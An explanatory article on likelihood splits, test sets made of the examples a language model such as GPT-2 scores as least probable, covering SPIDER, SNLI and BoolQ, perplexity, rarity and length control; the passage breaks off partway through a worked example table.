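# Testing language systems on rare inputs: held-out sets chosen by a language model's likelihood

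## Test sets, random splits and the probability of a text

A likelihood split divides a collection of language examples into a training set and a test set. The test set consists of the examples to which a language model, a program that computes probabilities for text, gives the lowest probability. The split is meant to measure how well a system handles rare inputs. Most tests in natural language processing, the field that builds systems to handle human language, use randomly chosen examples instead. A system can score well on such a test and still fail on many unusual inputs.

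### Three tasks and their datasets

A dataset for a language task is a list of inputs, each with the answer a system should produce. Much of the evidence on likelihood splits comes from three datasets: SPIDER, SNLI and BoolQ.

SPIDER pairs questions in English with queries in SQL, the language programs use to request information from a database. For "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?" the right query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4`, which counts the rows of a table that meet the condition. Researchers call this task semantic parsing, the translation of a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning. For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), eleven students wrote 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries over 200 databases, which took about 1,000 hours. Under the main measure, exact matching, a system gets credit only if every part of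 its query agrees with the students' query, although the order of items within a part does not matter. This measure can mark a correct query as wrong if the students wrote it differently.

Each input in SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to label the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it leaves the matter open. For example, a premise about a soccer game with several males playing entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport." Bowman, Angeli and colleagues collected the pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) by showing photo captions to about 2,500 online workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one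 that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs. The researchers gathered four more judgments for a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five annotators agreed on a label in 98% of these, but all five agreed in only 58%, so a fair number of the labels are open to argument.

BoolQ holds about 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) took the questions from Google searches, so the people asking wanted to know the answer and were not writing for a test. One question is "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" The passage describes the Great Storm of 1987, which caused casualties in England, and the answer is yes. In a sample that the researchers sorted by hand, the passage stated or denied the point outright for only 38.7% of the questions. The others, like the hurricane question, needed some inference.

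### Training, development and test sets

Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the system's internal numbers so that its answers come closer to the right ones. They use the development set to make choices such as how long to train or which of several versions to keep. They set the test set aside until they have made those choices. In SNLI, Bowman and colleagues kept 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for testing, and left 550,152 for training.

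The separation is necessary because a system can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Bowman and colleagues trained a fairly simple classifier whose inputs included individual words and pairs of words. It correctly labelled 99.7% of the sentence pairs in the training set and 78.2% of those in the test set. Only the test figure measures performance on sentences that were not used in training. Development sets have a milder version of this problem, because choosing the version of a system with the best development score favours versions that scored well partly by luck. Some organisers therefore withhold the test answers. GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding datasets, has a server that scores submissions against private test data (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*).

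Accuracy is the share of test examples that a system answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. When accuracy is high, the error rate is often more informative. For example, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% doubles the error rate, from 5% to 10%.

Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a program that ignores the question and always answers "yes" gets 62%. SNLI has three labels in nearly equal numbers, so a program that always gives the same label gets about a third. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be poor on BoolQ but much better than guessing on SNLI. The practical upper limit on BoolQ is about 90%, which is how often the original annotations agreed with those of three of the dataset's creators, who carefully relabelled 110 examples. The best system that Clark, Lee and colleagues tried reached 80.4%.

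### What chance does to a test set

In a random split, a computer assigns examples at random to the training, development and test sets. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes testing on "independent and identically distributed" held-out examples as part of the dominant approach to building machine learning systems. The phrase means that every example comes from the same source by the same process, without regard to the others. The test score is then a fair estimate of how the system would do on further examples from that source, but the inputs people later give the system seldom come from it.

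Datasets also contain near-duplicates, and shuffling scatters them across the training and test sets. Each SNLI caption was used in several pairs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) prints three that share the premise "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane". Their second sentences say that the person is training the horse for a competition, ordering an omelette at a diner, or outdoors on a horse. If each pair is assigned to the test set at random with probability 0.2, a test pair that shares its premise with two others has at least one of them in the training set with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. Bowman and colleagues avoided this in their official split by letting each caption occur in only one of the three sets.

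The problem was worse in older datasets for turning questions into SQL. Yu and colleagues point out that these contained some four to ten paraphrases of the question for each query, so the same query appeared in both training and testing. A system could answer correctly by recognising which stored query a question resembled. In SPIDER, they put all questions about each database on the same side of the split. The best system they tried then reached 12.4%, against 33.0% for the best system when the questions were split at random.

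Removing the duplicates would not change the proportions of different kinds of text. If a certain kind of question makes up 1% of a dataset, it makes up about 1% of a random test set, and a system that fails every such question loses only about one percentage point. When most of the dataset consists of common phrasings, the score mostly measures performance on those. A researcher who wants to test uncommon phrasings has to find them first, which requires some measure of how expected a piece of text is.

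### The probability of a text

A language model assigns probabilities to the items that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) introduce the idea in *N-gram Language Models* with an unfinished sentence, "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully...". A reader expects "blue", "green" or "clear" next, and hardly "refrigerator". An autoregressive language model computes a probability for every possible next item, and these probabilities add up to one. "Autoregressive" means that each prediction depends only on the items that came before.

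A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Radford and colleagues' GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent strings of letters tend to have their own token, while an infrequent word is split into several. Because the smallest tokens are single bytes, the model can compute a probability for any text, including misspellings and foreign names.

To get the probability of a whole text x, made up of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

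p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The same rule works for a text that follows another. The probability of an SNLI hypothesis given its premise is the product of the probabilities of the hypothesis's tokens, each given the premise and the hypothesis tokens before it.

Products of this kind shrink quickly. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give a product of 10⁻²⁰, an awkward number for a computer and for a reader. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The result is the log-likelihood:

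log-likelihood(x) = log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so a text's log-likelihood is negative. Taking logarithms preserves order, so the less probable of two texts always has the lower log-likelihood.

Every further token adds another negative term, however ordinary the token is. Long texts therefore tend to have low log-likelihoods simply because they are long. Perplexity removes this direct effect of length. It takes the average over the n tokens, changes the sign and undoes the logarithm:

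perplexity(x) = exp(−log-likelihood(x) / n)

It runs in the opposite direction, so that a higher perplexity means a less expected text.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The probability of the text is their product, 0.001. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −1.6, −2.3 and −3.0, which add up to a log-likelihood of about −6.9. Dividing this by three and changing the sign gives about 2.3, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 10. This means that the model's uncertainty at each step was, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The table compares this text with two others.

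| Text | Token probabilities | Product | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 10 |
| Twice as long, equally surprising | the same three, twice over | 0.000001 | −13.8 | 10 |
| Long and ordinary | ten tokens at 0.4 each | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 2.5 |

Doubling the text doubles the log-likelihood and leaves the perplexity unchanged. In the bottom row, the long, ordinary text is less expected than the short one by log-likelihood but far more expected by perplexity. The two measures can rank the same pair of texts in opposite orders, so which examples count as rare depends on the measure used.

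Both numbers depend on the model as well as the text, so a text can only be called improbable under a particular model. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes and tested each on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The smallest version, with 117 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), had a per-word perplexity of 37.5, and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, had 17.5.

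### The models and the origin of the method

The main experiments on likelihood splits use GPT-2 and three other models. All four first went through pretraining, in which they learned from large amounts of general text. Researchers can then fine-tune such a model by training it further on examples of one task.

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes GPT-2, an autoregressive model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) presents T5, which takes a text as input and writes another as output, so that translation, classification and question answering all have the same form. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT that Liu and colleagues trained for longer and on more text. *ELECTRA* (Clark,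 Luong and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of the same name that learned to pick out the tokens in a passage that a smaller network had replaced.

These models date from 2019 and 2020, so results obtained with them describe systems several generations older than those of 2026. GPT-2 is more practical for scoring text than RoBERTa and ELECTRA because it predicts each token from only the preceding tokens, as the product formula requires. RoBERTa and ELECTRA use the words on both sides of a position.

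In 2022, Ameya Godbole and Robin Jia proposed the likelihood split in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, later published in the Findings of EACL (Godbole and Jia, 2023). A scoring model, GPT-2 in their experiments, computes the log-likelihood of every example in an existing dataset. The least likely examples go into the development and test sets, and the rest train the task model, which is the system being tested. Godbole and Jia reason that no training set, however large, can contain every utterance, so a reliable language system must generalize from the common utterances it saw in training to the rare ones it will meet later.

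## What it means for an utterance to be rare, and whether likelihood measures it

An utterance is anything a person says or writes on one occasion, such as a question typed into a search engine. It is rare if its source seldom produces it, so the same sentence can be ordinary in a court judgment and very unusual in a text message. Nobody knows the true probability with which English speakers produce a given sentence, so Godbole and Jia approximate it by the sentence's likelihood under GPT-2. How good this approximation is depends on the kind of rarity one has in mind and on how accurate the model is for improbable text.

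### Four kinds of rarity

An utterance can be rare because it contains rare words. Godbole and Jia call a word rare if it occurs at most once per million words, according to SUBTLEX-US, a list of American English word frequencies. By this standard, SPIDER contains 561 rare words and SNLI 13,478. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser limit of ten per million.

A rare construction arranges ordinary words in an unusual way. "Playing a sport are some men" describes the same scene as SNLI's "Some men are playing a sport", but hardly anyone would write it. Word frequencies can't distinguish the two sentences, because they contain the same words.

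The subject matter can also be rare while the words and grammar are ordinary. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives the example of a pond "filled to the brim with Diet Coke". Rare subject matter differs from rare knowledge. A question about who was mayor of a small town in 1931 is easy to understand, but few people could answer it. Godbole and Jia want to test whether a system can process unusual sentences, and leave little-known facts to other tests.

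An utterance can be rare in one source of text and common in another. "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?" is typical of SPIDER, though few people will ever ask it. "How are you?" is one of the most common questions in English but would be very odd in SPIDER. The choice of scoring model affects which source's rarity the scores reflect. Fine-tuned scoring uses a model that has learned from other parts of the dataset, so its scores more closely reflect rarity within that dataset. Prompted scoring more closely reflects rarity in the web text on which GPT-2 was trained.

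An unusual word, an unexpected word order and a strange topic each lower the probability of some tokens. Log-likelihood combines these effects into a single score that does not show which of them was responsible, so two examples with the same score can be rare for different reasons.

### Why counting does not work for sentences

Counting how often something occurs in a large collection of text measures rarity well enough for most words, but this method soon fails as sequences get longer. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) compared the test and training portions of WikiText-103 and found that 6% of the pairs of adjacent words in the test text, and 31% of the three-word sequences, never occurred in the training text.

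A much larger collection helps only with short sequences. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after it was assembled. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were new, but 98% of the ten-token sequences were. A count would therefore be zero for nearly every sentence of more than about ten tokens, whether sensible or gibberish.

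There is a simple way to estimate how much a collection leaves out. If a sample contains N items, and N₁ of them occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next item will be new is

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N

If 900 of the 1,000 sentences in a sample occur only once, the next sentence has about a 90% chance of being new. LeBrun and colleagues applied this estimate to OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For sequences of three or more words, the chance that the next one would be new was still substantial after ten million samples. Statisticians use the term zone of "large numbers of rare events" for the range of sample sizes in which new items keep turning up. LeBrun and colleagues think natural language would remain in this zone even with samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text now available for training.

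Sentences that are each very rare can together make up most of what people say. Suppose a language had 100 stock phrases with a probability of 0.1% each, and 900 million other sentences with a probability of one in a billion each. The stock phrases would account for 10% of all utterances and the other sentences for 90%. Someone who heard a million utterances would hear each stock phrase about a thousand times, but would almost certainly never hear any given one of the other sentences. A system that could handle only sentences it had already seen would fail most of the time.

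It also follows that nearly every example of any real length in a dataset is improbable, including those in the head. The head and tail differ only in degree, so separating them requires a measure that can rank sentences with a count of zero. A language model can do this because it computes the probability of a new sentence from patterns it learned from other sentences. LeBrun and colleagues contrast the Diet Coke sentence with "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized." Neither is likely to have occurred before, but most people would agree that the first is far more probable.

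### Meaning and grammar in a single number

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out what a sentence's probability consists of. A speaker has a message m and expresses it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is the sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

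If errors are uncommon, the log-probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly log P(m), which reflects how often people express that message. One error lowers this by a penalty that is about the same from one sentence to another. Messages differ so much in probability that these differences can easily outweigh the penalty. For example, if the penalty is 8, a faulty sentence whose message has a log-probability of −30 gets −38, well above a faultless sentence whose message is at −50.

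GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 and on Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from 2024. When two sentences differed only slightly, the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. The researchers then pooled all the sentences and measured how well the scores separated the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No model and no version of the score exceeded 0.75. As in this second, harder test, a likelihood split ranks unrelated sentences against each other, so its tail will contain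 both unusual messages and badly formed text.

### Hard cases

A long, ordinary sentence can have a lower log-likelihood than a short, odd one just because it is longer. LeBrun and colleagues generated sentences with a GPT-2 model, and the odd two-word text "anticipating experience" has a log-probability of −21.7, while an ordinary 19-word sentence that begins "this is the reason i'd like to take advantage" has −53.1. Godbole and Jia therefore also make length-controlled splits, which compare only texts of equal length.

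A typing error makes a sentence less probable, but often by less than the difference in probability between one sentence and another. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on MNLI, a dataset like SNLI but with sentences from other genres. They then compared its perplexity on normal examples and on examples with one misspelled word in the premise. Perplexity picked out the misspelled examples with an AUC of 0.439, slightly worse than chance. Errors do still appear in the low-likelihood tail. Godbole and Jia print one held-out SNLI hypothesis that reads "There is a crown outdoors", where the writer evidently meant "crowd".

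An everyday sentence can also be unlikely because it contains an uncommon name. Hu and colleagues point out that a good model *should* give "Cordelia went to the store" a lower probability than "He went to the store", because people write about Cordelias less often. A routine database question about an obscure city should score low for the same reason. The low score is correct as an estimate of how often those exact words occur, but it would mislead a researcher looking for unusual grammar. Godbole and Jia are content to include such cases, and their own example of generalizing to the tail is a familiar type of question about an uncommon name.

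A sentence that is normal among speakers of a dialect will probably get a low likelihood from a model trained mostly on standard written English. Arora and colleagues found that perplexity responds strongly to a change of domain, for example from movie reviews to business reviews, though they did not test dialects. If dialect has a similar effect, a low likelihood shows that the dialect was scarce in the training text, not that few people speak that way.

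Conversely, text that a model has memorised can be unusual and still get a high likelihood. Merrill and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Sequences of more than ten tokens that occurred in the training data had about half the loss of those that did not. The researchers note that such sequences might also be easier to predict for other reasons, but they doubt that this explains much of the difference. Sequences that occurred more often also had a lower loss.

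This makes a large difference over a whole sentence. Twenty tokens with an average loss of 3 give a log-likelihood of −60, and halving the loss raises it to −30. An unusual example that also appears on a web page in the training data could therefore rank among the most typical ones. Such overlaps are common in web collections. Merrill and colleagues took 1,000-token samples from the Pile's validation documents and found that 25% of the samples shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with the training data.

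Repetition has a similar effect on perplexity. Arora and colleagues tested MNLI examples with the phrase "and true is true" added five times to the premise. GPT-2 usually gave these a lower perplexity than normal examples, with an AUC of 0.196, because repeated words are easy to predict. Total log-likelihood avoids this problem because each added token can only lower it.

### An experiment with known probabilities

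Nobody can check a model's estimates against the true probabilities of real English sentences. LeBrun and colleagues got around this by making an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2-medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and defined the language as whatever the network generated, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence in it.

They then trained other networks on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 new ones. The networks were GPT-2 models of different sizes and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. For each test sentence x, the error was the difference between the model's log-probability and the true one:

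error(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_true(x)

An error of −2.3 means that the model gave the sentence about a tenth of its true probability.

The models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and did so more severely for rarer ones. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average error on sentences drawn from the language itself is zero for a perfect model and negative for any other. (With its sign reversed, this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The large difference in error between common and rare sentences is more informative.

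Too little training does not fully explain the error. After about five passes through the training data, GPT-2-medium assigned almost exactly the right probabilities to the sentences it was trained on, including rare ones. On new sentences, the error remained, as did the gap between common and rare ones. When the researchers trained models on 30 million sentences, with 500,000 new ones in each round, the error shrank at first and then levelled off. Pretrained GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the artificial language had the same problem, which matters for likelihood splits because Godbole and Jia's scoring models are also pretrained.

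Long sentences tend to be rare, so small errors at each token might have added up to produce the pattern. LeBrun and colleagues checked this by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this product, so accumulation did not fully explain the pattern.

Probabilities must add up to one, so a model that gives too little to some strings gives too much to others. The common sentences were not overestimated, so the researchers looked at corrupted ones. They applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the resulting 15 million strings. The model's estimates were too low or about right after a few edits, but became much too high as the edits increased. Random sequences of tokens also got too much probability. Among low-probability strings, the model therefore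 gave too much probability to gibberish and too little to the rare but well-formed text that the language produced.

LeBrun and colleagues say they do not know how closely their artificial language resembles a real one. It probably has less structure than English. They suspect that the task was easier both for this reason and because most of the tested models had the same design as the network that generated the language. If so, errors on real English would be larger.

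### Later work on rare text

Algayres and colleagues found a related weakness in 16 small models trained on 10 or 100 million words, roughly the amounts used in research on how children learn language. A large language model wrote pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea". Swapping the two nouns made both sentences nonsensical. The researchers tested whether each small model gave the sensible versions a higher average log-probability. They repeated the test for words of different frequencies and for two kinds of grammatical error.

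Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on rare words than on frequent ones for the models trained on 10 million words, and about 16 points lower for those trained on 100 million. On the test of meaning, the gaps were 32 and 29 points, respectively. So when a sentence contains a rare word, a low score may be weak evidence that the word doesn't make sense there. These models had only around 150 million parameters, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

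"Rare events" has another meaning in current research. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with the chance that a model will *produce* a particular harmful output, which may be as low as one in a billion. Accurate estimates of that chance would not show whether the model's scores for unusual human sentences are right.

### What the errors do to a ranking

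A likelihood split uses only the order of the scores. If a model underestimated the probability of every sentence by the same factor, each log-likelihood would fall by the same amount and the split would not change. An error that grows steadily with rarity is also harmless, because it moves the rarest sentences further down without changing the order. The order changes when two texts of similar probability have different errors. The table shows both situations with invented numbers.

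| Text | True log-probability | Error | Model's log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, well-formed | −40 | −2 | −42 |
| Less common, well-formed | −60 | −5 | −65 |
| Rare, well-formed | −80 | −12 | −92 |
| Badly garbled | −90 | +10 | −80 |

The model ranks the three well-formed texts in the correct order, even though its errors on them differ. The garbled text is the least probable of the four, but the model ranks it above the rare, well-formed one. A researcher who used the model's scores to hold out the least likely of the four would therefore put the rare sentence in the test set instead of the garbled text.

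This mistake helps a test of unusual but valid language, though it leaves the garbled text in the training set. It probably makes little difference in practice, because the overestimation that LeBrun and colleagues found began only after several random edits, and most faulty examples in a dataset contain just a typing error or two. LeBrun and colleagues also reported average errors, and individual sentences vary around the average, so some examples near the cut-off will land on the wrong side of it.

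### Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar data

Researchers had already used likelihood for out-of-distribution detection, where the aim is to recognise inputs that come from a different source than the training data, so that a system can decline to answer. Godbole and Jia cite this work as a precedent, but point out that the examples in a likelihood split all come from the same dataset and were collected in the same way.

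*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that raw likelihood can fail badly at detecting inputs unlike the training data. A network trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria was tested on whether it gave lower likelihoods to sequences from classes discovered later. The AUC was only 0.626. The scores depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor indicator of whether its class is new. The result for images was worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.089. A model trained on pictures of clothing nearly always gave higher likelihoods to pictures of handwritten digits, which contain more empty background, and background pixels are easy to predict.

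Their remedy was to train a second model on corrupted copies of the data, usually with 10% to 20% of the positions changed at random. The corruption destroys meaningful patterns but preserves general statistics such as the amount of background. The likelihood ratio subtracts the second model's score from the first:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood raised the AUC to 0.755 for DNA and 0.994 for the images. But *Resultant* (2024) shows that the subtraction helps only if the background model gives unfamiliar data a higher average log-likelihood than familiar data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one also has to identify the background statistics before modeling them.

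Ren and colleagues did not try the method on text, but one of the scores Hu and colleagues tested works in much the same way. It subtracts the log-frequency of each token from the sentence's log-likelihood and divides by the length. It was one of the two best in their comparison, although it too stayed within the limit of 0.75. A likelihood split could use such a score to concentrate on unusual combinations of words. The split would then give less weight to rare words, which Godbole and Jia count among the challenges their splits pose.

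Arora and colleagues distinguished two ways in which text can be unfamiliar. In a background shift, the genre or style changes but the features that determine the answer stay much the same, as when a system trained on movie reviews has to judge business reviews. In a semantic shift, those features change, as when news articles belong to categories absent from training. The researchers compared GPT-2's perplexity with a RoBERTa classifier's confidence as ways of recognising unfamiliar text. Perplexity was better in 11 of 12 background shifts. With SNLI as the familiar data and MNLI as the unfamiliar data, for example, its AUC was 0.967, against 0.756 for confidence. Confidence was better in both semantic shifts, with an AUC of 0.789 for the news categories, against 0.602 for perplexity.

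Likelihood is therefore more sensitive to how a text is written than to whether it calls for a new kind of answer, and unfamiliar writing is not always harder for a system. A classifier trained on short movie reviews correctly classified 93.8% of other movie reviews and 94.4% of business reviews, although perplexity distinguished the two almost perfectly. The accuracy of a classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% to 77.9% when it was tested on MNLI. Perplexity separated familiar from unfamiliar text about equally well in both cases, so it did not indicate which change would cause more errors.

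## How a likelihood split is built

To build a likelihood split, a researcher needs an existing dataset, an autoregressive language model to serve as the scoring model, and a fraction p of the examples to hold out. People have already written and labelled the examples, so the procedure costs computing time but no new annotation. Godbole and Jia proceed as follows:

1. Compute a score s(x) for every example x in the dataset. The score is the log-likelihood of the example's text under the scoring model.
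2. Sort the examples by score.
3. Move the fraction p with the lowest scores into an evaluation set.
4. Use all the other examples as the training set.
5. Divide the evaluation set at random into a development set and a test set.

For instance, with 1,000 examples and p = 0.2, the 200 lowest-scoring examples are held out from training, 100 for development and 100 for testing.

### Why the development set comes from the tail

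Because step 5 is random, the development examples are as rare as the test examples. This matters because researchers use the development set to decide which version of a task model to keep. Suppose a model's accuracy on common questions is 90% after both 2,000 and 6,000 training steps, while its accuracy on rare questions rises from 60% to 66%. If the builder had taken the development set from the head, researchers would see only the accuracy on common questions and have no reason to prefer the later version. Godbole and Jia cite work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who found that this kind of mismatch between development and test sets makes systems look worse at generalizing than they are.

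This gives the task model some help that it would not have if nobody had collected rare inputs in advance. The help was modest in the SPIDER experiments. Godbole and Jia tuned T5's learning rate, batch size and number of training steps on a random split and used the same settings for every other split. They tested the model every 256 steps during training and kept the best version.

### What the model scores

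In SPIDER, each input is a single question, and its score is its log-likelihood. The SQL query does not affect the score, so a question with a complicated query falls in the tail only if its wording is improbable.

Each input in BoolQ and SNLI has two texts, and Godbole and Jia score the second given the first because how the two fit together matters. For example, "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" is an unusual question on its own but a natural one after a passage about the Great Storm of 1987. The first text's tokens affect the probabilities but add no terms to the sum, so a long or strange passage does not by itself put a BoolQ example in the tail.

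| Dataset | What comes before the scored text | Scored text |
|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | the words "write a database question:" | the question |
| BoolQ | the passage, then "Ask a question about the passage:" | the question |
| SNLI | the premise, then "This hypothesis is" and the label | the hypothesis |

The SNLI prompt includes the right answer, so the score measures how unusual the hypothesis is for its class. After a premise about men playing soccer, "The men are asleep" would be surprising as a statement that follows from the premise, but is fairly ordinary as a contradiction. BoolQ's prompt leaves the answer out. Godbole and Jia chose these prompts because they seemed the most natural, and did so before seeing how any task model performed.

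### Prompted and fine-tuned scoring

Prompted scoring uses GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, with no further training, and the same model scores every example. Without a prompt, GPT-2 would score a SPIDER question as if it were the opening of a web page. Adding the prompt "write a database question:" makes the model assign a higher probability to questions, and presumably to ones about counts, averages and lists. The scores depend on the wording of the prompt, and Godbole and Jia report results for only one wording per task.

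In fine-tuned scoring, the scoring model first trains on the dataset so that its probabilities fit that kind of text. The model must not score its own training examples, because it may have partly memorised them. Godbole and Jia avoid this by randomly splitting the dataset into k equal parts, called folds. For each fold, they fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the other k − 1 folds and use it to score the fold it has not seen, so every example gets one score.

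With k = 3, SPIDER's 8,034 examples form three folds of 2,678. For each fold, a copy of GPT-2 gets the 5,356 questions in the other two. The copy trains on nine tenths of these, and the remaining tenth is used to pick the version with the lowest perplexity. Training runs for at most 2,000 steps of 32 questions, or about 13 passes over the data. SNLI is much larger, so its limit of 15,000 steps allows only about one and a half passes.

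For BoolQ and SNLI, fine-tuning uses the same prompts as prompted scoring, and the copies learn to predict only the question in BoolQ or the hypothesis in SNLI. For SPIDER, fine-tuning replaces the written instruction with a marker that GPT-2 uses to separate documents.

Step 2 then sorts scores from k different models in one list. If one model gives somewhat lower scores than the others, the fold it scored will be overrepresented in the tail. A builder can check for this by counting how many held-out examples come from each fold.

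The two methods can also differ in how they score repeated phrasings. If thirty SPIDER questions begin in the same peculiar way, a fine-tuned model will have been trained on most of the others when it scores any one of them, so the opening won't lower that question's score. GPT-2 with a prompt hasn't been trained on these questions and should give all thirty low scores.

### Controlling for length

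Longer texts tend to have lower log-likelihoods, so the tail of a dataset contains many texts that are there only because they are long. For example, if texts are ranked by total log-likelihood, a 20-token text with a log-likelihood of −60 goes into the tail before a 6-token text with −22, even though the longer text has a higher average log-probability per token (−3, compared with about −3.7).

Ranking by perplexity reverses the order. The short text has a perplexity of exp(22/6), or about 39, and the long one has exp(60/20), or about 20. Godbole and Jia rejected this solution because it over-corrected, filling the evaluation set with short examples.

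They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that a single token can strongly affect an average over few tokens. Suppose two texts each contain one very surprising token, with a log-probability of −10, and all their other tokens have −2. A text of 6 tokens then has a total of −20 and a perplexity of 28, while a text of 20 tokens has a total of −48 and a perplexity of only 11. The first tokens of a text are also hard to predict, because little comes before them, and they make up a larger share of a short text.

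Godbole and Jia instead keep the total log-likelihood and compare only texts of similar length. They replace step 3 with three smaller steps:

1. Count the words and punctuation marks in each scored text.
2. Sort the examples into groups, or buckets, by this count.
3. From each bucket, move the fraction p with the lowest scores into the evaluation set.

The evaluation set still contains about a fraction p of the dataset's examples, but now it has nearly the same mix of lengths as the training set. In BoolQ and SNLI, only the length of the question or hypothesis counts, because the score covers only that text.

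The count comes from NLTK, a standard text-processing toolkit, rather than from GPT-2's tokens. GPT-2 splits an infrequent word into several tokens, each of which can lower the score. Two questions in the same bucket can therefore have different numbers of GPT-2 tokens, and the one with rarer words will tend to have more. Grouping by GPT-2 tokens would remove part of that difference.

Length control also makes the SPIDER splits easier and most of the SNLI and BoolQ splits slightly harder.

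### Constraints on labels and SQL elements

Splitting a dataset by likelihood score alone can also change the proportions of its labels. If improbable BoolQ questions had the answer "no" more often than others, a program that always answers "yes" would score lower on the tail than the 62% it gets on the full dataset, and part of any fall in accuracy would come from the labels rather than from rare language. For BoolQ and SNLI, Godbole and Jia therefore split the examples of each label separately and combine the results, so that the training and evaluation sets have the same label proportions as the full dataset.

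SPIDER has no labels to balance, but its queries contain elements such as function names. If a function appeared only in the evaluation set, a task model would have no chance to learn it. Godbole and Jia follow a procedure by Peter Shaw and colleagues, swapping examples between the training and evaluation sets until every element in the evaluation set also occurs at least once in training. This keeps the test focused on unusual questions, but it moves some examples from the tail back to the training set and replaces them with more probable ones.

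A likelihood split does not keep related examples together. Unlike in SPIDER's official split, questions about the same database can appear in both the training and test sets. Godbole and Jia treat unfamiliar databases as a separate problem and want to test rare utterances within familiar ones. SNLI pairs that share a photo caption can also be divided between the two sets. To prevent this, one could score whole groups of related examples, for instance by averaging their scores, and hold out the lowest-scoring groups. The test set would then contain some ordinary examples that belong to unusual groups.

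### A worked example

The table shows ten questions like those in SPIDER, with invented scores. The length is the number of words and punctuation marks, and for simplicity each of these is also one token for the scoring model.

| | Question | Length | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | How many singers are there? | 6 | −13 | 9 |
| B | How many students are there? | 6 | −14 | 10 |
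| C | Which airlines fly to Reykjavik? | 6 | −26 | 76 |
| D | Which curlers hail from Saskatoon? | 6 | −35 | 341 |
| E | Who captained the schooner Kestrel? | 6 | −33 | 245 |
| F | What are the names of the students who are older than 20? | 13 | −36 | 16 |
| G | How many of the flights in the database go to Los Angeles? | 13 | −41 | 23 |
| H | What is the average age of the singers who come from France? | 13 | −39 | 20 |
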